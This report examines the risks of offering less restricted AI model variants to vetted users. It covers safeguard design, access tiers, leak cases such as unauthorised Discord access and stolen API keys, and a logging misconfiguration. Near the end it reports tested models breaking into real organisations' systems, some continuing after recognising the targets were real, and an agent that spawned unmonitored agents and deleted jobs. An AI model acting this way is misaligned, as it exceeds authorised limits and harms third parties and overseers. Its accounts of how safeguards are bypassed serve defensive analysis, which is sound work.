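# Risks of running less restricted variants of one AI model for trusted users

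## What a less restricted variant is and who uses one

A less restricted variant of an AI model is a version with some or all of the usual safeguards removed, which the developer offers alongside a more restricted version. The US companies Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, both added such variants to their product lines in 2026. The public gets the more restricted version, while security teams, biologists and some public bodies can get the less restricted one after the developer checks who they are and what they do. A scheme that runs these checks is called a trusted access programme, and the people and organisations that pass are called vetted users.

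Companies offer less restricted variants to trusted users because the same skills serve attackers and defenders. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank's engineers fix it, but could also help a thief exploit it. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work because of this dual use, but defenders still need the most powerful capabilities. Offering a less restricted variant only to trusted users is a compromise that depends on containment, which means limiting the variant and its abilities to the people and purposes the developer approved. A leak is any event that gives an unapproved person access to the variant, its weights or a close copy of its abilities.

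### Where the safeguards sit

A language model consists of its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer. Vetted users do not have a copy and instead send text over the internet to servers that run the model and return text, so the developer can place other systems between the weights and the user.

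Refusal training changes the model's weights. The developer trains the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests by default. A system prompt is a hidden set of instructions that the developer places before the user's text and can rewrite at any time without changing the weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests in tests of the company's September models on the consumer site claude.ai. Classifiers are separate AI systems that screen requests or answers and block or reroute those they classify as dangerous. Since system prompts and classifiers lie outside the weights, a developer can apply them to one customer and remove them for another while both use the same model.

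A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all jailbreaks that work across many requests. It says it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

### Four ways to build one

The simplest way to make a less restricted variant is to remove classifiers and leave the model's weights unchanged. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for signs of distillation, which is training another model on a model's answers to give it similar abilities. When they detect any of these, an older and weaker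 model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user receives a notice. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in early use, and in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5.

Anthropic has kept this design. Its September pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, shares "identical model weights", and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026) also describes the current pair as one underlying model. Outside the blocked subjects, the difference in performance can be very small. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened.

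A model with its classifiers lifted still refuses some requests. In tests reported in the September system card, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests at rates comparable to recent Claude models. These results contradict a loosely worded passage in the same card that describes the model as having no safeguards. The refusals probably come from refusal training, which stays in the shared weights. However, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. This matters for containment because an intruder on a vetted account could make such claims as easily as the account's owner.

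OpenAI took a different approach in April 2026, fine-tuning a model to refuse less. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, which produces new weights. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes GPT-5.4-Cyber as a version of GPT-5.4 with a lower refusal boundary for legitimate security work. The model also gained abilities such as binary reverse engineering, which means examining a compiled program for malware or flaws without its source code. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of the next such model on 7 May, and GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber have followed. Because a fine-tuned variant's permissiveness is in its weights, a thief who copied GPT-5.4-Cyber would have a permissive model ready for use, without having to remove the refusal training present in the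 ordinary GPT-5.4.

Developers also keep versions that have not been trained to refuse. Anthropic calls its version "helpful-only", and the system card describes it as free of all safeguards. The trusted access programmes do not offer this version to customers. Anthropic uses it for testing, because testers learn little about what a model could say about a pathogen if it refuses to answer. In an evaluation of automated influence campaigns, for example, the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic considered the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated targets instead of people.

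The remaining construction is a lock, in which one service can behave in both ways and a signal unlocks the permissive behaviour. If the signal is a phrase or password in the prompt, anyone who learns it can unlock that behaviour. An account flag is harder to share, because the developer's servers check it and can clear it. OpenAI uses account flags in Daybreak, its current cybersecurity programme. Even after approval, an administrator must enable Daybreak for particular users or projects. The user must then turn it on for the request, either with a toggle that is off by default or with a field in a request sent by a program. With the toggle off, an approved user gets the standard refusals.

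In practice, developers combine these methods. Mythos and OpenAI's specialised cyber models, for example, are both behind an account check. How a variant is built still affects what a thief would need. Anthropic has no separate file of Mythos weights to guard because the public product uses the same weights, whereas a developer that fine-tunes a permissive version has an additional, more dangerous file.

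### Anthropic's cyber programmes

Anthropic began with Project Glasswing in April 2026, which gave companies Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, for defensive work. Fortune (2026) listed Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the recipients. Roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also received it. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries in June, bringing the total to roughly 200. No later count appears to be public. Mythos 5 replaced the preview a week after the expansion, but according to Anthropic, a US export-control directive of 12 June soon interrupted access.

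A second route, the Cyber Verification Program, ran alongside Glasswing and gave vetted security professionals a single level of reduced safeguards on the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic reorganised this programme into three tiers, and Glasswing members are moving into the highest, Specialized Access, which allows each organisation 25 places. If all of the roughly 200 partners moved and filled their places, about 5,000 people would have the most permissive access Anthropic sells.

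The October change also made more people eligible to use the Mythos models. In April, only organisations that Anthropic had selected could use one. Under the current rules, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), every tier includes the Mythos models, and an independent researcher can apply for the lowest tier with a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The tier determines how far the cyber safeguards are relaxed, so the name Mythos no longer refers to a single level of restriction.

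The table compares Anthropic's tiers with OpenAI's. It includes penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A red team is a group that does this work.

| Tier | Who may apply | Approved users | Work it opens | Checks and security conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Incident response, malware analysis, validation of vulnerabilities | Identity or business verification; multi-factor login; access keys replaced at least every seven days |
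| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Authorised penetration testing, development of exploits and offensive tools | Proof of professional standing; phishing-resistant login; background checks; organisation-controlled devices; limits on outbound network traffic |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only | Up to 25 | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | In-depth review together with the US government; the Red Team conditions plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
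| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments, adults applying alone | No cap stated | Vulnerability triage, malware analysis, validation of patches | Review of identity, trust information and intended use |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved businesses and enterprises | No cap stated | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Separate approval; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval and a verified security setup |

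For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for evidence it can check independently. A testing firm can provide a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted report, statement of work or client reference from the past twelve months. By contrast, the organisation itself attests that it meets the security conditions. These conditions will tighten on 15 December 2026, when Defense Access will begin to require phishing-resistant login and will no longer permit long-lived access keys.

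Approved organisations may add people without a new application. In the two higher tiers, Anthropic limits additions to members of the team named in the application. On its developer platform, an organisation that exceeds its limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. The rules are looser in the lowest tier. On the Team subscription plan, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, and the administrator cannot restrict it to the people who do security work.

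All tiers prohibit mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. Members may use the models on their own organisation's code and infrastructure, but need a second approval to use them for clients. Anthropic gives this approval mainly for managed services, where the member's staff operate the model and the client sees only finished results that those staff have reviewed. Products that let customers prompt the model directly are not yet eligible. Members must let Anthropic retain their traffic so that it can look for misuse, unless they have an exemption. The retention period for Mythos models is 30 days.

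Anthropic turns some applicants away for reasons largely unrelated to their competence. The October edition of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the risks that someone diverts the capabilities and that a government compels access. It also announces a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Many more organisations use Mythos without prompting it themselves. Since August, the model has powered Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Any Claude Enterprise customer can buy Claude Security. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) added a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which provides models, threat research and on-site engineers to the defenders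 of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and now runs its trusted access under the name Daybreak. The only published indication of the programme's size is a goal from April, when OpenAI said it was scaling up to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It is unclear how many it has admitted since.

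A member's access depends on the model as much as on the tier. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models. For GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Astra, a Blue user gets reduced refusals only inside an organisation that also holds Red approval, and the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, require Red outright. OpenAI therefore relaxes the standard safeguards on its strongest models last and for the fewest people. All Red organisations are eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval, and programs can reach it only from allowlisted network addresses.

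OpenAI forbids members to resell Daybreak, pass other people's requests through it, or build it into anything their customers use. Members may test systems they do not own only with explicit authorisation. Some safeguards apply even with Daybreak Red. A purchase or contract does not guarantee admission.

### Biology access and the division by subject

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program adjusts only the cyber safeguards for its members, and the biology safeguards stay in place in every tier. In June, Anthropic promised a small number of life scientists the same model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still on.

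Biologists need such a route because Fable 5 blocks so much of their subject. Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, partly because of its own tests. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and they did better than specialised protein models without being explicitly trained for the task. The viruses tested carry gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Fable 5 therefore hands most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. In August Anthropic confirmed that its Fable models would keep blocking professional biology and drug development queries, and reported that the first participants had joined a life sciences programme it was setting up with the US government. Applicants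 now go through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which covers Mythos 5.2.

Organisations can apply through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* to do biological work on the company's mainline models. OpenAI directs those that need its most capable biology models to a separate programme, GPT-Rosalind. The terms are notable for addressing insiders, people with legitimate access who misuse it or pass it on. On the form, organisations attest that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls such as periodic access reviews and background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats. Members must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual unauthorised access. OpenAI may suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

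Dividing access by subject limits what an intruder can do with one stolen login. Someone using a penetration tester's Claude account is still subject to the biology classifiers. The division gives no protection if the model's weights leak, because the classifiers that enforce it are separate from the weights, and only the refusal training would remain.

### Google, governments and evaluators

Google's practice is closer to a delayed release than to a pair of variants. On 30 September 2026 the company said it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public for the time being and release it only to a limited group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Restricting a whole model still raises the question of whether access can be contained, but there is no public version that users could jailbreak to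 get the restricted abilities.

Public bodies both use these programmes and help vet applicants. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA received Mythos Preview, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Government red teams can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access if they name the team and its lead and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI lets governments apply through a separate route. The US government takes part in Anthropic's review of every organisation that applies for Specialized Access.

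Evaluators receive the least restricted versions. Before a release, Anthropic engages outside testers who may examine a model with harmlessness training, without it, or both. These testers are probably far fewer than the vetted customers, but if a version without harmlessness training leaked from one of them, it would lack even the refusals that Mythos retains. Developers' own staff also use the variants. For instance, Anthropic's protein designers worked with Mythos 5 on candidate drugs before outside biologists received it.

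### What can escape

Leaks from these programmes can take five forms, and the developer's power to undo the damage differs greatly between them.

- Login access. An outsider uses a vetted user's password, key or open session, or a vetted user lends it out. The developer can revoke the credential, which ends the access. Answers that the outsider has already saved are beyond its reach.
- Configuration, such as the text of a system prompt, the phrase that opens a lock or the settings of a classifier. The developer can change all of these and so make the leaked details stale, though knowledge of how a safeguard works may still help someone to design a jailbreak.
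- Dangerous outputs, such as working exploit code or laboratory instructions. Nobody can call these back. An exploit loses its value as owners patch the flaw it uses, but no patch exists for a method of making a pathogen.
- A distilled copy. The developer can close the accounts that are collecting answers, and the copy then stops learning from that source. It has no means of switching off a copy that already runs on someone else's hardware.
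- Model weights. Revoking a key ends access to the developer's servers, but nothing recalls copied weights. Their holder can run the model out of the developer's sight for as long as the hardware lasts, and can fine-tune away the refusals that remain.

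## Cases in which restricted models reached people without permission

Restricted AI models have reached unapproved people several times since 2023. The most relevant case is Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic had no public version of that model, but relied on the same kind of containment that a less restricted variant would need. Other cases involve stolen or accidentally published keys, or copies of weights that recipients passed on. Unauthorised access lasted a few days in one case and about two months in another, but it never ended in cases where weights got out.

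### The Discord group and Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April for the roughly fifty organisations then in Project Glasswing. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) describes the forum as a Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models.

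Bloomberg's account relies on one anonymous person, who supplied screenshots and a live demonstration of the model, according to the passages quoted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026). Gizmodo reported that this source claimed to belong to the group. The demonstration makes the access hard to doubt. The group's use of the model is less certain, because the only witness had an interest in seeming harmless. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no evidence that the access went further.

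The group got in with help from a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group combined that person's credentials with information from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. The breach had exposed how Anthropic named the online locations of its earlier models, and the group used this to guess the new model's location. A security vendor's interview, *TechRound interviews Secure.com CEO on the future of AI security*, adds that the group used shared accounts and API keys belonging to authorised contractors. An API key is a secret string that a customer's program sends with each request, and the developer's servers treat anyone who sends it as that customer.

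According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, hackers breached Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool it used, and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Published accounts of these events don't mention any Glasswing organisation. The weak point was a firm that worked on Anthropic's models, which vetting customers would not have covered.

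No harm is known to have resulted. The group reportedly avoided security work and asked Mythos for simple things such as websites, although Anthropic's tests had shown the model finding thousands of unknown software flaws and writing working exploits for them. Tom's Hardware attributes this restraint to a wish to avoid Anthropic's attention. If so, the restraint would have helped hide the group, because a system that screens for dangerous requests would have had almost nothing to flag. The group also gained access to other unreleased Anthropic models, according to Bloomberg's source.

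The group had access for at least two weeks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, repeated Bloomberg's report that it still did. He also interviewed David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, who thought a leak was close to inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. Lindner added that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. A state probably could have done the same, since the group needed only a willing contractor and some guesswork, and intelligence services routinely recruit contractors. But Lindner offered no evidence that any state did.

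### The API key in Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes an access failure that involved the same model in the same month. According to The Next Web's summary of the disclosure, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, firms whose staff rate and correct a model's answers, exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and then used models outside their assigned work. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the flaw was in a data collection platform and that the access ran through the vendor environment, not through the service that ordinary customers use.

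An unauthorized access route stayed open for several weeks. For roughly two of them, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, contained the access within 90 minutes, and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights or customer data or entered the company's core networks.

Anthropic responded quickly, taking ninety minutes after someone told it about the access, but Mythos Preview had already been exposed for more than 12 days. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Anthropic's own monitoring would have ended the access soon.

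Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged that the conversations posed a low risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the contractors probably did not work on biological weapons. He is far more worried that someone used the key for distillation, which would look like ordinary use in any single conversation.

### Whether the two accounts describe one event

The Discord group and the API key are probably part of the same event, but Anthropic does not appear to have publicly connected them.

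The two accounts may describe the same incident, since their dates fit closely. Two weeks after the announcement on 7 April is 21 April, the day Bloomberg published, and a reporter's request for comment would be an outside tip. Both accounts involve contractors and a vendor's environment, and in both the intruders reached other models besides Mythos Preview. If the TechRound interview is right that the Discord group used contractors' API keys, the method is similar too. The Risk Report covers February to July 2026 and describes the API key case in some detail. It would probably also cover the Discord group if that had been a separate breach of Anthropic's most sensitive model, but the published summaries describe only one such incident.

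Some details of the two accounts fit less well. Bloomberg's source described one contractor's employee sharing access with outsiders, whereas the Risk Report concerns several contractors at more than one vendor, and the published summaries mention no outsiders. Guessing a model's location is also different from exploiting a flaw in a data collection platform, though an intruder might need to do both. Bloomberg reported that the group still had access. If Bloomberg's own enquiry had been the tip, Anthropic would probably have shut the group out before the story appeared, unless the source was describing the situation a few days earlier.

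The evidence supports counting one leak of Mythos Preview rather than two, with a dwell time of about two weeks. Second-hand reporting could easily have produced the differences between the accounts.

### Published and stolen keys

Most documented cases of unauthorised access to AI models involve API keys. Programmers leave them in code by mistake, and criminals search for them on a large scale.

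Keys to models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were published by accident twice in 2025. In May the journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had left a key in public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models, including unreleased versions of xAI's Grok and some apparently built around data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, a security firm that scans public code for secrets, had warned only the employee on 2 March, and the key still worked on 30 April, when the firm alerted xAI's security team. In July Marko Elez, who worked for the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, published another xAI key, which gave access to 52 models. Krebs reported that this key still worked after the code was removed. There is no public evidence that anyone used either key to do harm.

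Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to other firms through its Azure OpenAI service. In July 2024 it found that someone was using paying customers' access keys to make content that its rules forbid. It sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia that December, and in February 2025 it named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, the group collected credentials that customers had left exposed in public, bypassed the service's safeguards, and sold access to others with instructions for producing harmful material. Buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The group was in effect selling its own less restricted variant of a public service. Resale of this kind can give many people access through one customer's exposed credentials.

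Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a stolen key that led to attacks on other organisations. The thieves were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. While breaking into several companies, they took one victim's AI keys from its software suppliers. They used one of those keys for about three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain, probed an identity platform, continued attacking a nonprofit they had already breached, and worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards.

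One of these operators also ran a system for harvesting credentials of all kinds. It downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, took them apart and scanned them for secrets developers had left inside. It sent working credentials directly to a Telegram group, sorted into more than 100 types of source. A key to a restricted model collected this way would be one item among thousands, and the thief might not know at first what it gave access to.

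The ShinyHunters affiliates used ordinary Claude models, so this was not a leak from a trusted access programme. But vetted organisations store their keys in much the same places as everyone else and share them with many of the same suppliers. Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to replace their access keys at least every seven days. That rule would have considerably shortened a three-week theft, unless the thief could also steal the replacement keys.

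Comet makes Opik, a platform on which companies test and monitor their AI applications. Opik needs its users' API keys to call the models. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how an intruder got into some of Comet's internal test workspaces between 24 and 26 October 2026 and took 29 keys to AI providers. The intruder used only an ordinary user's key from an inactive account, without administrator rights. Comet learned of the intrusion when one of those providers noticed unusual activity. There is no public information on which models the 29 keys gave access to.

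### Weights that recipients passed on

In two older cases, the model weights themselves leaked after the developer had sent them to outsiders. Today's trusted access programmes do not send out weights.

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. It offered them to academics, public bodies and industrial laboratories for non-commercial research, and decided on applications case by case. This restriction failed about a week later, when someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan and copies spread from there. Meta asked websites to take the files down, but it could not remove copies from people's own machines. That June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to the company about the risk of fraud, malware and harassment. Hobbyists and researchers built a lot of software around the models. No major harm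 has been traced clearly to the leak, and the models were weak by current standards.

In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and testers noticed that it closely resembled the models of Mistral, a French developer. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. It carried a watermark, a hidden feature that can help a developer trace where a copy came from, which may have helped to identify the customer. Mensch did not demand the file's removal and suggested only that the uploader credit Mistral.

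The leaker was a legitimate user in the Mistral case and probably in the LLaMA case too. Neither seems to have wanted to hurt anyone. The employee in the Mistral case appears to have been motivated by enthusiasm, like the Discord group, and identity checks and business registrations are badly suited to detecting that motive.

### What case reports miss

The table sets the cases side by side. It treats the two accounts of Mythos Preview as one event.

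| Case | Who had approval | Dwell time | Who noticed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Approved researchers | Permanent | The public, once the files were online | None clearly traced |
| Mistral, 2024 | Early customers | Permanent | The public, once the file was online | None known |
| Azure OpenAI keys, 2024 | Paying customers | Unclear | Microsoft | Sexual images made without consent |
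| xAI keys, 2025 | xAI staff and a US government employee | About two months for the first key; unclear for the second | GitGuardian | None known |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | About 50 organisations, and contractors for assigned work | About two weeks | An outsider | None known |
| Claude key used by ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | An ordinary customer | About three weeks | Anthropic | Attacks on several organisations |
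| Comet, 2026 | Holders of 29 provider keys | Up to three days | An AI provider | Unclear |

The intruders that AI providers caught had broken into companies, mass-produced forbidden images or caused a burst of strange traffic. The Discord group did nothing so conspicuous and came to light because someone talked to a reporter. The people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu published the files themselves. Someone who obtained a vetted user's login, used it in moderation and told nobody would therefore probably be missing from the table. A foreign intelligence service would behave this way, so the absence of states among the known intruders is only weak evidence that no state has had access.

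Intruders are hard to detect even when they do damage. Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen keys against the customers who owned them, and according to ai.rud.is it caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time. That comparison is impossible when a contract prevents the developer from keeping the customer's traffic. Logging can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic had been running models without biology classifiers for eleven months before it found out, on the same vendor platforms from which the contractors took their key.

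Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, looked for unreported leaks by placing canary tokens in two million AI prompts. A canary token is a unique string, such as a web address or a false password, that nobody has an honest reason to use, so any use of it means that someone has read the text around it. The tokens revealed three breaches at providers, theft of prompts, and providers that ignored customers' settings against keeping data. Moore works for Dragos, a company that sells security products. His experiment tracked customers' text, not access to restricted models, but it found these breaches by a method that hardly any customer uses.

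Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic's Risk Report is unusually frank, and Mowshowitz credits the company with disclosing embarrassing failures that it could have withheld. But Anthropic redacted one incident in full. The Next Web reported that an instance of Claude, asked by the company to review the draft, judged that incident to be among the most informative about the model's alignment. The incident may not have involved a leak, but its redaction shows that even the most open developer withholds some of what it knows. Other companies publish much less, so Anthropic's prominence among these cases is little evidence that its containment is worse than theirs.

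No public case appears to involve a vetted customer deliberately using a less restricted variant against a victim. The closest examples are the contractors, who had permission for some work and went beyond it. However, the programmes are young, and such misuse may be hard to detect because a penetration tester working outside an authorised job sends requests that look very similar to permitted ones.

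Anthropic's only direct statement on malicious use is in its September report, which covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company wrote that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos. This deserves some weight because Anthropic searches most Mythos traffic for misuse, there were few users, and a campaign as noisy as that of the ShinyHunters affiliates would have been hard to miss.

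Anthropic's statement is weaker evidence than it appears, because it may describe only the cases in the report, which Anthropic selected as the most notable and novel. The period was also short. By the end of August, partners had had access to Mythos Preview or its successor for less than five months, with an interruption in June. Anthropic credits its safeguards for the clean record, which is plausible for Fable but much less so for versions of Mythos whose cyber safeguards it had lifted. The contractors were also using Mythos Preview without permission during the same period. The statement covers only malicious use, so it could be true no matter how many people used the model without permission but also without malice. Anthropic does record one exception among its misuse cases, which involved illicit distillation of a Fable or Mythos-class model.

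## Cases in which safeguards were off too widely or approved tests did harm

Containment can fail without any theft. For eleven months, a wrong setting at Anthropic gave tens of thousands of contractors access to models without the usual biology classifiers. This counts as a leak because Anthropic had not approved the contractors for a less restricted variant. In 2026, approved testers were running models without cyber safeguards, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations, which nobody had approved as targets.

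### Eleven months without biology classifiers

In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic from what the company calls its human feedback platforms, where data-labelling contractors work. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms during that time, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The great majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

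The cause was a flag on the platforms' traffic that Anthropic meant only for internal use. The flag turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic never reached any review, and staff could find a dangerous conversation later only by going back to the raw transcripts. Developers can normally use logs to catch what a classifier has missed, but here a single mistake removed both safeguards and left no sign that anything was wrong.

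This departed from Anthropic's announced policy. In a May 2025 document, Anthropic wrote that it exempted some users from these classifiers after manually vetting their legitimacy, policy compliance and information security. Outside vendors vetted the contractors instead, and Anthropic later concluded that many vendors could not have screened out even the lower of its categories of biological and chemical attacker. It also conceded that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer. The group of contractors was about ten times as large as Specialized Access would be at full capacity.

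Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from exercises in which red-teamers deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

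The review is reassuring about the 62 transcripts but less so about the red-teamers. Anthropic itself thought that posing as a red-teamer would have worked for an attacker, yet staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. If five of them had come from someone with bad intentions, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three. The review also relied on one model to decide what to flag and covered only biology, so it would probably have missed someone collecting answers for distillation. Short conversations are not necessarily safe either. Mowshowitz argues that a single exchange could help an attacker a great deal if only one or two obstacles remain.

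Most of the contractors probably did not know that the classifiers were off, and people who expect a refusal have little reason to ask for harmful help. The near absence of abuse among the 50,000 people with access is therefore weak evidence that they could be trusted with a dangerous tool.

Because of the gap, Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about. It also corrected its February Risk Report, which had not treated the feedback platforms as a source of risk, and raised its rating for that period from "very low" to "low".

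The inference seems right, and Mowshowitz's summary of the August report includes further examples. Misconfigured filters failed to keep certain transcripts out of Anthropic's training data, and nobody noticed for several generations of models. In another case, an employee whose AI use nobody monitored gave an open-ended job to an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran without permission checks or monitoring because of some old instructions. Anthropic found out because the agent deleted other jobs, apparently by accident. Mowshowitz is troubled by how long such mistakes last and how widely they apply. One likely reason they last is that a safeguard left off by mistake causes no error messages or user complaints, so nobody has a reason to look.

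### Break-ins from a partner's test environment

Before release, developers test a model's cyber skills with the cyber classifiers off. In a common test, called capture-the-flag, the model has to break into a fictional organisation's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The test network should normally have no connection to the internet.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. All six took place in or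 through an environment run by Irregular, a security firm that tests models for developers. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

This first search missed some transcripts of runs that had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that it had asked to investigate, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered these for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that remained. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse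 severity.

| Model | Runs | What it reached | Whether it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Third parties' systems | Broke in after it was unable to abort the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Credentials and several hundred rows of production data at one company | Continued after recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 systems that ran its code, and a security company's database | Continued, while its written reasoning described the internet as simulated |
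| Internal research model | 1 | One company's internet-facing application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

In the three incidents disclosed in July, the models ran without classifiers or misuse monitoring but kept their safety training. Mythos customers whose cyber safeguards have been lifted get a similar combination. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Neither company knew this until July.

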